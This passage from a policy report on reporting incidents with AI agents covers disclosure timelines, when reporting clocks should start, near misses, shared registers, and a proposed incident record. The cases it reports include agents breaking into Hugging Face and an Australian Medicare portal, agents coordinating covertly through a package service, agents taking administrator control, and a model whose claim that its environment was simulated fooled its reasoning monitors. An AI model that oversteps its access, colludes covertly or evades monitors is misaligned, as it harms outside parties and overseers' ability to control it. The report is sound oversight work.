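The gap between event and disclosure in Bouke's table ranges from less than a month to eleven months. In the case with the longest gap, agents uploaded files in October 2025 so that they could cite them, and the incident became public in September 2026. Most reports on evaluations omit the date of detection, but three cases have fuller timelines.

| Step | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Philadelphia police |
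|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts on the outside system | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Earliest signal | About 26 May, in OpenAI's own systems | None known before August | The website marked the tip as spam |
| Operator recognises its agent's part | 20 July | 11 August | By 7 October |
| Operator notifies those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 9 October |
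| From first act to notification | 9 days | 84 days | 81 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, did much to keep the delay to nine days. OpenAI was investigating an alert about its own systems when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its systems, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same event.

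In the Australian case, OpenAI waited 30 days after detecting the access to tell anyone in the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish its investigation first. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

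Delays can continue after an operator sends a notice, so a record should give both the time the operator sent it and the time someone read it. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

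Late disclosure also distorts trends. The AI Incident Database files the Australian case under 18 June, the date of the event, so anyone who counted June's incidents in August would have missed it. The most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were, so charts should mark them as incomplete.

### When the clock starts

A deadline that runs from "discovery" depends on who has to recognise what. OpenAI's account contains at least four dates that could count as discovery. The deadlines below assume that a 72-hour rule covered each stage.

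| Date | What someone at OpenAI had recognised | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there had been disallowed internet access | 29 May |
| 27 June | Agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network | 30 June |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the package service | 8 July |
| 20 July | The agents had probably taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion | 23 July |

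The first three deadlines fall before the agents took any data from Hugging Face, and the last falls ten days after the main intrusion ended. If an incident counts as discovered only once someone knows who the victim is, the operator can have most of the relevant facts for weeks before the time limit starts to run.

It is better to start the clock when anyone working for the operator, including contractors, has evidence that an agent acted outside its scope, even if that person doesn't know whom the agent affected or how serious the event is. On-call staff handle many alerts, so this rule would start many clocks, and it is practical only if the first notice can be very short.

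Even this rule fails when nobody checks the evidence. Evidence of the Australian access existed from 18 June, but OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as "billions" of runs. Recording both when the evidence first existed and when someone read it would distinguish slow monitoring from slow reporting.

### What near misses add

Organisations in aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators use single reports to find causes and large collections to find patterns. One aviation scheme sorts human causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

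The alert of 27 June shows what such a scheme could have recorded. The agents' takeover of the package service was the unsafe act, and the impossible tasks were a precondition. Letting the evaluation continue was a supervisory decision, and the leaders' limited knowledge of the message board was an organisational problem. All four factors were present two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Laboratory reports of harmless releases have revealed patterns in the same way.

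Reporting every near miss separately would produce many reports. In *Permission Denied*, a test of coding agents that Bouke cites, a strict policy blocked an action in nearly 700 of 2,051 trials. A near miss should get its own report if a person stopped it where no technical control would have, if only one barrier remained, or if the agent used a method new to the operator. AISI's case meets the first condition. Other near misses can go into periodic totals, together with the number of runs.

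Operators that search more thoroughly also tend to count more incidents, which gives them a reason to search less. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, and it noticed the relevant transcripts only while assembling material for an outside review by METR. An operator that publishes a count should also state how many transcripts it searched, how it searched them and how many it examined closely.

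A large search can still miss incidents. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had reasoned that its environment was simulated and the monitors accepted this. A register that relied on those monitors would have omitted the incident.

### Proposals for shared reporting

The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. This differs from the distinction between containment failures and near misses. An open connection can be a hazard even if no agent has used it, because the OECD's definition of a hazard includes circumstances as well as events.

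Automatic labelling makes the totals harder to use. The AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* describes agents hacking company systems. The monitor labels this entry a "hazard", on the ground that the article describes no realised harm, but labels its separate entry on the Hugging Face intrusion an "incident". Adding the two categories therefore counts that intrusion twice. Labels should be assigned to events, with the articles about each event listed underneath.

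The United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the Hugging Face case as an early warning of loss of human control. According to Bouke, it called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Aviation's standard is demanding because airlines know how many flights they operate and independent bodies investigate crashes. AI developers publish no equivalent total and largely decide who may examine their failures.

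METR wants independent investigations of root causes, The Decoder reports. These would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central taxonomy and register for "AI-bio" incidents and near misses. The register would build on schemes such as the Federal Select Agent Program but include more laboratories and work that uses AI. It would cover biological accidents, which GovAI expects to become more likely as AI helps hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories attempt advanced experiments. If an agent in an automated laboratory ran an unapproved experiment that exposed a technician to a pathogen,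 the event would be both an AI containment failure and a biological release. Each field's register would need to include the other's reference number for the event so that a combined total didn't count it twice.

### A minimum incident record

Bouke asks that every incident report state whether the agent could finish its task within scope, whether it had a way to stop, what let the effect through, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and the main dates. The proposed record below adds the entries needed to classify an incident and rate its severity. It is filled in for the AISI case from public accounts.

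| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator and developers | AISI ran the test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Sanctioned scope | Solve a simulated network challenge, using the internet to download tools |
| What enforced the scope | No technical limit or explicit ban on acting against outsiders |
| Models and safeguards | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the developers' cyber classifiers off |
| Could the agent finish within scope? | Yes in some runs, though a faulty prompt suggested otherwise in others |
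| Kinds of failure, in order | Outside resource use only |
| What let the effect through | Deliberately open internet access |
| Number of runs | 122 in total, 10 with unsanctioned actions |
| Number of actions | 19, grouped by AISI |
| Channel between agents | Public messages and reused accounts on GitHub |
| Blocked attempts | A maintainer refused malicious code, total not currently known |
| Could the agent stop, and did it try? | Not currently known |
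| Those affected | The maintainer, GitHub and people who received messages or files |
| First act and first alert | 25 July and 28 July |
| Containment | Within about an hour of the alert |
| Notification and disclosure | Around 4 August, and later that month |
| First to notice | A student outside the project, who didn't know that AISI was running the agent |
| What may remain | Copies of messages or files beyond GitHub's reach |
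| Could the agent have altered the evidence? | It edited its public posts, and AISI reports no attack on its own systems |
| Severity: harm so far / if one more barrier had failed | 1 / 2–3, provisional |
| Search behind the record | Automated scanning and expert review of all 122 runs |

A form like this needs testing before anyone relies on its totals. *Benchmark Contamination* reports a test in which two outside coders applied a different disclosure form to 41 documents. Their agreement was poor, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mainly about when a field applied, and less about what the documents stated. Each field here would need a written rule for when "not applicable" is correct, and two people should complete the same records separately to show where those rules fail.
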